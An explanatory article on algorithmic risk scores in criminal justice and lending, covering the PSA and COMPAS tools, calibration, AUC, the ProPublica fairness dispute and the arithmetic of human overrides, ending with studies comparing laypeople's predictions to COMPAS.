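# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in criminal justice, credit and income assessment

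## What are risk scores, and who makes decisions with them?

A *risk score* is a number or category that a statistical model produces to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a defendant will miss a court date or a borrower will stop paying. Courts, lenders and public agencies have used such scores for decades. Usually a judge, loan officer or caseworker (the *decision maker*) sees the score and makes or confirms the decision. Laws and office policies often rely on the decision maker to catch the score's mistakes.

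### A bail hearing and a loan application

Suppose police in a US county arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence) and one missed court date in the past two years. He has never served a sentence in jail or prison, and nothing in his record is violent. Staff at the county's pretrial office look up these facts, and software converts them into points under the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system that many US courts use. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, publishes the points in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). This man's points are as follows.

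| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| What the judge sees | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

Had he been 23, the two points for age would have gone and his new-arrest score would have been 4.

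A fixed rule then turns the scores into a *recommendation*, a proposed decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. The formula yields either a signature bond, which lets the man go without depositing money, or cash bail, which he must pay before he can leave. Suppose it yields cash bail. The judge reads the recommendation, hears the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and perhaps learns that the missed court date fell on the day the man's daughter was born. If she then orders a signature bond, she has made an *override*, a decision that departs from the recommendation.

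The loan case is similar. A woman applies for $15,000 to buy a car. The lender pulls her credit file, which shows one late payment in the past two years, credit cards at 80% of their limits and an oldest account of four years. The lender's model estimates her probability of default at 17%, and its policy is to decline anyone above 15%, so her file reaches a loan officer with a recommendation to decline. The file also contains a letter from her bank admitting that the late payment was the bank's error. The model has no field for letters, but the officer can read this one and approve the loan anyway.

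### From past cases to a score

To build a model like the lender's, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes, here old loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and picks input factors that the lender will also have for new applicants. A fitting procedure then finds the weight for each factor that best reproduces the old outcomes. A common procedure is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability *p*. With invented weights, the formula behind the car loan could be:

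log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.0 + 0.8 × (late payments) + 1.0 × (share of card limits in use) − 0.05 × (years of credit history)

For the applicant, the right-hand side is −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%. Without the late payment wrongly recorded on her file, the sum would be −2.4, or about 8%, so the error doubled her estimated risk and put it above the cutoff.

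Statistics alone cannot determine the cut-off for high risk. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue that whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high is a normative choice. A lower cut-off produces more *false positives*, predictions of an outcome that does not happen. A higher one produces more *false negatives*, failures to predict an outcome that does. In lending, whoever sets the cut-off has to decide how many borrowers who would have repaid to refuse in order to prevent one default.

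Records of past cases are also incomplete. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Outcomes are visible only for people who got the loan or the release, a problem called *selective labels*, so errors about everyone else stay hidden. Earlier human decisions therefore shape both the data used to train the model and the data available to check it.

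*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the outcome occurs in about 30% of the cases it scores at 30%. Many court tools report a position on a scale instead of a probability, so a judge needs separate figures on how often the outcome occurred among earlier defendants at each level.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, developed the PSA and offers it for free. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers derived it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Its nine factors cover age, the current offence, any pending charge, past convictions, past missed court dates and past incarceration, and each of its three scores uses some of them. Staff don't need to interview the defendant. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi,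 the weights apparently come from a logistic regression whose results the developers rounded to whole numbers. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids staff to combine the three scores into one, or to calculate them by hand, which could introduce errors.

The PSA itself does not include a recommendation. Each local court system writes its own table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. (Dane County's formula serves the same purpose.) Researchers estimated the risks from data, but local officials chose what to do at each level of risk, so two neighbouring counties could treat the 22-year-old differently on identical scores. This matters for judging overrides, because a judge who departs from the recommendation may doubt the prediction, or may accept it and disagree with the county's policy.

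### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that Northpointe, now equivant, developed in 1998. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote in *Loomis*, a 2016 challenge to the tool's use in sentencing, that its original purpose was to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment (text on FindLaw). It uses information from the criminal file and an interview to produce a report with risk scores and a separate assessment of needs such as housing or drug treatment.

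Northpointe publishes the outline of the risk formula. For violent reoffending, the software multiplies subscales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education by weights and adds them up. It then subtracts weighted terms for the person's current age and age at first arrest to get a raw score. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software ranks this score against a comparison population, called the norm group, and reports which tenth it falls in. Typically 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

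A decile of 8 therefore means that the person looks riskier than about 70% of the norm group, and the agency picks which norm group to use. It does not mean an 80% chance of rearrest or any other outcome. Finding out how often people are actually rearrested requires following them up. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, did this for people on probation and found rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low-risk category, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high, so nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest.

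The company does not publish the weights, so outsiders have tried to infer them. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) took scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. According to the documentation, age enters the formula as a simple weighted term. The lowest scores would then fall along a straight line, but they do not. For general reoffending, each extra year lowers the score by an estimated 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. On this estimate, ageing from 22 to 32 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while the entire medium band in the 2012 guide's main norm group is only 0.6 wide. The reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could check, which is roughly what the researchers object to.

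Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Rudin and colleagues count 137 questionnaire variables. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different critical article, the company insists that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 concern needs. Some of the gap is probably a matter of counting, since an input can itself be a subscale made of many questions: the 2012 guide lists 25 items under the general risk scale and 28 under the violent one. (The better-known quarrel, over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants, turns on how one measures error.)

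Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) describes the smaller, pretrial version of COMPAS as a weighted sum of eight factors, including employment and length of time in the neighbourhood. Only licensed users can see the weights. Northpointe developed the scale on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had obtained release, so it had the selective labels problem from the start.

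Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most deployed criminal justice tools are classical weighted formulas, not machine learning in the modern sense. They could identify only one real-world exception, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that averages many decision trees. One likely reason is that a criminal record can be reduced to a handful of numbers, which leaves little for a complex model to discover. If anything, vendors have moved toward simplicity. For example, equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* advertises a revised COMPAS with "point-additive, transparent" scoring. When a judge cannot see how a score was calculated, it is often because the formula is secret rather than because the mathematics is complex.

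### Where courts use these tools

Every US state and the District of Columbia has criminal justice agencies that use risk or needs assessments, according to *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services* (Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack, 2023). The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* lists six points where they are used: pretrial release, jail, prison, discretionary release, parole and probation. The prison and probation service of England and Wales has its own instrument, OASys.

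California has the best recent figures. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) records that all 58 of the state's trial courts use a pretrial tool, and that their pretrial programmes produced 191,381 risk reports between July 2024 and June 2025. This total excludes the Los Angeles court, so the true number is probably much higher. Thirty-seven counties have chosen the PSA or are switching to it. Only San Diego uses a tool from the COMPAS family, a revised version of a seven-item pretrial scale.

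An older national count, the Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, used research from around 2019 and 2020. It estimated that over 60% of the US population lived in places with a pretrial tool. It found the PSA in jurisdictions with 56.3 million people and COMPAS in jurisdictions with 4.3 million. The PSA therefore reaches far more people at the bail stage, although COMPAS dominates the academic debate. The count leaves out prisons, probation and sentencing, which account for much of COMPAS's use.

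### Credit scores and income estimates

A credit score works like the car-loan formula, except that a higher score means lower risk. The best-known American score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850 and summarises how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a debt. It is based on credit bureau records of payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, recent applications and the mix of loans. It does not include income, so a lender typically uses its own model or policy to combine the score with income and the details of the loan.

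In income assessment, lenders estimate what an applicant earns when documents are missing or look doubtful, and public agencies make similar estimates to check who qualifies for a benefit. Researchers often study a more artificial version of this task using the "Adult" dataset, which Barry Becker extracted from 1994 US census data. It covers 48,842 people and records whether each person's income was above or below $50,000. A model trained on it predicts which side of that line a person falls on from age, education, occupation, hours worked and similar facts. In a typical experiment, volunteers see a profile and the model's prediction and then make their own guess.

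The census dataset is convenient for experiments because it is free and every case has a known answer. But its income figures are old, and $50,000 in 1994 is worth more than $100,000 today. Volunteers' wrong guesses also have no consequences for the people in the dataset, whereas officials use COMPAS scores to make decisions about real defendants. We can learn from the income task how people treat a machine's advice, but the results are weaker evidence about a judge with a full docket and a career at stake.

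### Advice, confirmation and appeal

"A human makes the final decision" can describe quite different jobs. The bail judge receives the risk score as *advice*. She rules on every case, and nothing happens to the defendant until she does.

Other people *confirm or stop* a decision that software has already made. A lender's system might decline an application and hold the refusal until an employee confirms it. An employee who makes little effort tends to leave the software's decision in place, and one who clicks "confirm" on every file has formally reviewed them all.

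In another arrangement, the software decides, and a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant *appeals*. The reviewer then sees a small and unrepresentative share of cases. They never see mistakes in an applicant's favour, or mistakes about people who lacked the time to complain or did not know that a model was involved.

The borders are not sharp in practice. Nineteen California courts automatically send the risk report to a judge once it is complete, and some courts review reports at any hour, before the defendant's first hearing. The report is formally still advice, but the judge has read it and the accompanying paperwork without yet hearing argument in court, so the judge's job can shift toward confirming the report.

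### Ways to rely on a score

*Overreliance* is following the tool when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right. The loan officer would have overrelied on the tool if he had meant to approve the woman because of the bank's letter, changed his mind on seeing 17%, and she would in fact have repaid. *Underreliance* is rejecting the tool when it is right and one's own judgment is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and it often causes overreliance.

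Someone has good *trust calibration* if they rely on the tool more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. This is harder than trusting it the right amount on average, because the officer has to tell the cases apart. He can do that best with *private information*, which means facts about a case that he can see but that aren't in the model's inputs, such as the letter or the birth of the defendant's daughter. If such facts lead to better decisions than either the person or the tool would reach alone, the pair has achieved *complementarity*.

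*Meaningful human oversight* is review by someone who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. A loan officer who may overrule the software but has ninety seconds for each file doesn't have enough time to meet this standard. An officer who has all afternoon but never opens the letter also fails to meet it, because they don't use the time and information they have.

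## How accurate, calibrated and fair are the scores?

How much a decision maker has to correct depends on how often the scores are wrong, and the usual measures of this can disagree. The most obvious measure is *accuracy*, the share of predictions that are right. It misleads when the outcome is rare, because a model can be highly accurate and still useless to a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people go on to reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

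Most studies therefore report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means the tool ranks everyone who had the outcome above everyone who did not. Researchers like the AUC because they can calculate it without choosing a cut-off. But a judge has to decide what to do with one defendant, not which of two is riskier.

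### How well the tools rank people

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and called the results "good to excellent". The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. An AUC is the share of pairs in which the tool gives a higher risk score to the person who had the predicted outcome than to the person who did not, counting a tie as half. The tools therefore put the two people in the wrong order in roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs. Northpointe's own validation study of COMPAS cited a less generous rule of thumb, that values between 0.60 and 0.70 suggest low to moderate accuracy. ProPublica quotes it in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods note behind a 2016 news investigation.

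In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. They gave most weight to the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors, in which the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies and those co-written by a tool developer typically reported higher AUCs.

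Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 at high risk of bias. One common fault was that US researchers could search only one state's records, so they recorded people who reoffended in another state as not reoffending. The rating scheme comes from medicine, and the reviewers concede that it may be too strict for research on crime. The tools clearly predict better than chance, but there is no good evidence that they do much better than these figures suggest.

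### Calibration

A tool can rank people well and still give the wrong probabilities. If the tool halved every probability it reported, the order of people would not change, and neither would the AUC. Fazel and colleagues explain that an AUC alone does not show whether "high risk" means a 30% or a 70% chance of reoffending.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, and both concerned Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it predicted 1.3 times as many, but the margin of error included perfect calibration. This is very little evidence, given that every use of a probability depends on calibration. Follow-up figures by category, such as New York's for COMPAS, fill part of the gap where agencies have collected them.

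Developers can repair bad calibration by rescaling the scores to match observed outcomes. Pollanen (2026) proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that if the rescaling keeps people in the same order, it doesn't make the tool any better at separating those who will reoffend from those who won't.

### Why most violence flags are wrong

Pollanen's main subject is new arrests for violent felonies before trial, which follow about 2% to 5% of releases in most US jurisdictions. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. Its *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which it flags people who do go on to have the outcome, divided by the rate at which it flags people who don't. The chance that a flag is correct then follows from Bayes' theorem:

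odds that a flag is correct = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × likelihood ratio

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in the whole group. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools at about 2 to 6. With a base rate of 3% and a ratio of 4, the odds that a flag is correct are 0.031 × 4 = 0.124, a probability of 11%. For a flag to be correct half the time, the ratio would have to exceed 32. The AUC alone does not show how often flags are correct. At an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flagged defendants have the outcome if the base rate is 50%, about 25% if it is 10%, and about 10% if it is 3%.

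Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reject the argument that violence before trial is too rare to predict, because the tools predict it much better than chance. They agree that it is rare, and put violent rearrest before trial at typically less than 1% to 3%. A tool can predict better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, if a flag raises the estimated risk of violent rearrest from 3% to 11%, about eight in nine of the people flagged would not be rearrested for violence.

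Selective labels pose a more serious problem for Pollanen's figures. Judges may already be detaining the most dangerous defendants, so the base rate among everyone arrested may be higher than the rate observed among people released. Pollanen responds by doubling the base rate to 6%. This lowers the required ratio to about 16, which is still far above what any current tool achieves. The difficulty is much smaller for more common outcomes, such as any new arrest.

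### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, opens with two people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old caught shoplifting who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

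Two cases prove nothing about a tool, but the journalists had also obtained thousands of scores through a public records request. For their main comparison they used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, treated medium and high scores alike as a flag, and counted new arrests, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. ProPublica published these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
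|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Angwin and colleagues called the software biased against Black people on this evidence.

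Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, since a flagged defendant of either race had about a 60% chance of a new arrest. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, researchers outside the company, reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sides' calculations, finding that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but had unequal error rates at every cut-off. Critics had said that ProPublica set the cut-off too low, but when the journalists flagged only high scores, the gap in false positives grew to three to one.

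ProPublica and Northpointe disagree because they use different denominators. Among Black defendants, 805 were flagged but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided this number by all 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest and got 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by all 2,174 flagged Black defendants, which gives 37%, close to the 41% for white defendants.

COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex than by race. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of women had a new offence within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Other tools may not be calibrated by race. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four kinds of model for predicting reoffending and found that three, including ordinary logistic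 regression, failed the test for calibration by race.

### How the same score can be calibrated and have unequal errors

In two hypothetical groups of 100 people each, 60% of people in the high-risk category and 20% of those in the low-risk category reoffend, so the categories mean the same thing in both groups. But the groups have different base rates, with 50 people reoffending in Group A and 30 in Group B. This means 75 people in Group A and 25 in Group B must be in the high-risk category.

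| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High category: reoffend / do not | 45 / 30 | 15 / 10 |
| Low category: reoffend / do not | 5 / 20 | 15 / 60 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 = 60% | 10 of 70 = about 14% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in Group B, even though the scoring does not use race and the categories are perfectly calibrated.

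Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *p* is the base rate and *v* the share of flags that are correct, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the same share of flagged people reoffend in each, the score cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so COMPAS was bound to have unequal error rates as long as its flags were equally reliable for both.

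Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader result that covers scores as well as flags. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

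*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by showing that the probabilities can be calibrated in each group while the yes-or-no classifications made from them have equal error rates. A judge who sees the probabilities loses no information, but the problem remains if she sees only "high" or "low", because by Chouldechova's formula the same label must then correspond to different levels of risk in the two groups.

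Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the conflict is. They start from a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. Its miscalibration within groups, plus the differences in average score between people of different groups with the same outcome, each suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total:

mean squared error × (Group A's share of reoffenders − Group A's share of non-reoffenders)

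The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In the example above it is 0.20. Group A supplies 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of the non-reoffenders, and multiplying the error by the difference between these shares gives a total unfairness of about 0.042. Since both groups are perfectly calibrated, all of it shows up as unequal scores for people with the same outcome. A developer who adjusts the score without changing its accuracy can only move the unfairness from one form to another. The total shrinks if the adjustment improves accuracy and grows if it reduces accuracy. The terms in the total can be positive or negative, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out and make the total misleadingly small.

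The choice between calibration and equal error rates remains open. The argument for calibration is that without it, a decision maker has a reason to read the same score differently depending on race. The argument for equal error rates is that people who will never reoffend deserve the same treatment regardless of group, and those in Group A are wrongly flagged far more often. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also notes that base rates differ more between men and women than between any racial groups, so a court that insisted on equal false positive rates would have to make even larger adjustments for sex than for race. A person checking the scores probably needs at least calibration within groups, since otherwise the same score could mean different risks in different groups.

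### Arrests are not offences

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, because nobody can observe offending directly. Suppose that 40 of every 100 released people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A model that is perfectly calibrated to rearrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood twice as risky, even though they reoffend at the same rate as people in the second.

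This matters for the base rates of 51% and 39%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), which reanalyses COMPAS, says racial gaps in rearrest could reflect differences in involvement in crime or in policing, and arrest records alone cannot separate the two. Comparing people with similar arrest histories does not solve the problem. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the comparison matches people whose offending is quite different, and the tools look less biased than they are. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used this comparison and found only modest bias in risk tools.

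Predicting only violent crime does not solve the problem of using arrests to measure offending. Arrests for rape are rare, so a tool trained on arrests may underestimate the risk that a sex offender will reoffend, according to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). Supervision also distorts arrest records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that parole and probation conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending.

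Heavier policing can also make records less useful for predicting who will be violent. Pollanen models two groups with the same 3% rate of violence and a tool that counts risk markers such as past arrests. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group. With these invented figures, 64% of the people flagged in the less policed group will be violent, compared with 11% in the more policed group. Real groups would differ in other ways too, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

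Desmarais and colleagues accept that official records are biased and recommend also testing tools against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports. They add that judges without a tool rely on the same records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would trust studies of missed court dates more, because missed court dates depend less on where police patrol.

### Miscalibration in credit

A lender can measure outcomes more easily because its own records show who stopped paying. It has difficulty scoring people it knows little about and accounting for changes in the economy.

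Some people have no record to score. For years the standard estimate was that 11% of US adults, or 25.9 million people, had no credit record in 2010. In June 2025 the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, corrected this to 13.5 million, or 5.8%, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025). Most of the others did have a record, but one too thin or too old to score, so the total without a score hardly changed. By 2020 only 2.7% of adults had no record and 87.5% had a score, according to MortgagePoint's *CFPB Updates Data on Credit Invisibles*. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) reports that, of 258 million adults, 7 million have no record and 25 million have one too thin to score.

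These counts do not measure how wrong the scores are for people who have just enough history to get one. Those scores probably have larger errors, because a single late payment makes up much of the evidence in a short file. An applicant with 20 years of records and one with 18 months can both get a score of 17%, and the figure does not show the loan officer that one score is based on much less evidence.

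A different error arises because lenders cannot observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Suppose that loan officers used to reject anyone with three late payments unless the applicant had a convincing explanation. The only past borrowers with three late payments are then those with good explanations, many of whom repaid. A model that learns from their loans will underestimate the risk of lending to other applicants with three late payments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why it is wrong to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. The assumption ignores anything the judge saw that is not in the data. Assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones has the same flaw.

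Scores can also drift, meaning that their relationship to the outcome changes over time. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) compares loans from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58% between 2006 and 2010, mostly because lenders turned away riskier applicants. But for a given borrower with a FICO score below 706, the weaker economy had raised the true probability of default. A lender that watched only its overall default rate would have concluded that its model had begun to overestimate risk, when it had begun to underestimate risk for these borrowers.

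Drift can make scores inaccurate without changing how they rank borrowers. If a recession doubled every borrower's odds of default, the AUC would stay the same, but a borrower whom the old model scored at 15% would now have a risk of about 26%. The lender in the car-loan example would keep approving people at its 15% cut-off, unaware that their risk had risen. Outcomes arrive too late to help much, so lenders often recalibrate with an estimate of the new overall default rate, a technique that *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) traces back more than twenty years. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumption about what has changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore treats a shift in the overall default rate as one of several possible causes, to be tested before correcting for it.

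### Reading a single score

If a judge has follow-up figures from her own court, she can use a defendant's COMPAS decile to see roughly how often earlier defendants in that decile were arrested again. That rate is a guide to current defendants only if policing and the mix of defendants have not changed much since.

Pollanen proposes printing this information on the report. For a typical violence flag, the notice would state that about one in nine such flags is correct, and that a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. The second figure assumes that detention prevents the offence. The notice would make the flag harder to misread, but it would not help the judge identify which of the nine would commit a violent offence.

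That limit applies even to a perfectly calibrated score. A probability describes everyone with the same recorded facts, and those people can differ in ways that matter. It also does not show whether the record is correct, so the woman applying for the car loan would get the same 17% if she really had paid late.

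## What could a person add to a score?

The main argument for having a person review scores is that the person may have private information, such as the bank's letter that lowers the car-loan applicant's estimated risk from 17% to about 8%. A model uses only facts recorded in the right format, while a judge or loan officer can use anything that turns up in the file or at the hearing.

The argument against adding a person's judgement is that people are inconsistent, while a tool gives applicants with identical records the same score at any time of day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that a judge's prediction draws on recorded facts that the tool also has, informative facts that the tool lacks, and noise, meaning striking cues that reveal little or nothing about risk. They count expressions of remorse as information, and the defendant's demeanour and fatigue as noise. A judge takes in all of this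 in the same few minutes and has to work out whether the defendant is remorseful or only appears to be.

The person might not use the extra facts at all. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. In an older study, judges said they weighed charges, record, employment and local ties, but they seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

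### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a tool is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers at random. On average, he will make 15 right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, which lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. This happens even though he isn't biased, because most of the tool's answers are right.

If *w* is the share of overridden cases in which the tool was wrong, then:

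change in right answers = number of overrides × (2*w* − 1)

If a person overrides the tool at random in 20 cases, the share of those cases in which the tool was wrong, *w*, is 0.25 on average. The expected change in the number of correct decisions is then 20 × (−0.5) = −10. Overrides improve accuracy only if *w* is above one half. If the tool had been wrong in 12 of the 20 cases, accuracy would have risen from 75% to 79%.

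Twenty overrides leave accuracy unchanged if the reviewer reverses 10 of the tool's 25 wrong answers (40%) and 10 of its 75 right ones (13%), so he has to reverse wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones to break even. If the tool were right 90% of the time, he would have to reverse wrong answers at nine times the rate, so a reviewer who improves the less accurate tool could make this one worse.

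This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. About eight in nine violence flags are wrong, so a judge could raise her accuracy by ignoring them all. Few courts would want that, because they think releasing a violent defendant is much worse than detaining a harmless one.

### When one error costs more than another

When a judge changes "detain" to "release", she does good if the defendant would have behaved and harm if he would not. The override is worth making if:

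*w* > cost of a wrong release / (cost of a wrong release + cost of a wrong detention)

If a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong detention, overriding "detain" to "release" is justified only when the override is more than 75% likely to be right. For an override from "release" to "detain", the threshold is 25%. A court with these values should require much stronger evidence to override toward release than toward detention. A court that thinks needless detention is the greater harm should do the opposite. For the violence flags, detaining everyone flagged makes sense only if a wrong release is more than eight times as bad as a wrong detention.

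A lender's cut-off implies a similar ratio. Declining everyone above a 15% risk of default makes sense if one default costs about as much as the lender earns on 5.7 repaid loans (85 / 15). The officer should then reverse a refusal only if the chance of repayment is above 85%. An applicant scored at 17% has an 83% chance of repaying, so most applicants refused at that score would have repaid, but the lender would lose money by approving them all. The letter raises this applicant's chance to about 92%, which is enough. Because she was close to the cut-off, much weaker evidence could have justified the override, but an applicant scored at 40% would need far stronger evidence.

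### Laypeople against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested how well people with little or no experience of criminal justice could predict reoffending. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions could match COMPAS.

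*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy rose five points, to 67%, when the researchers pooled the answers of the 20 people who judged each defendant. The mistakes of separate people partly cancel out, so the increase gives a rough idea of how much noise lowers individual accuracy. A bail hearing normally has one judge, so it lacks this benefit.

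Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants had seen only a handful of facts, nearly all of them relevant, and had learnt after every answer whether they were right. Judges read long and untidy files and may never find out what happened. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and gave feedback to only some of the participants. In Broward County they tested predictions of any new arrest and, separately, of arrest for a violent crime:

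| Share of predictions that were right | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback, last 10 of 50 answers | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The first column roughly reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback were right much less often than the 89% they would have achieved by answering "no" every time. They overestimated the risk even though they were told repeatedly in the instructions how rare violent arrests were.

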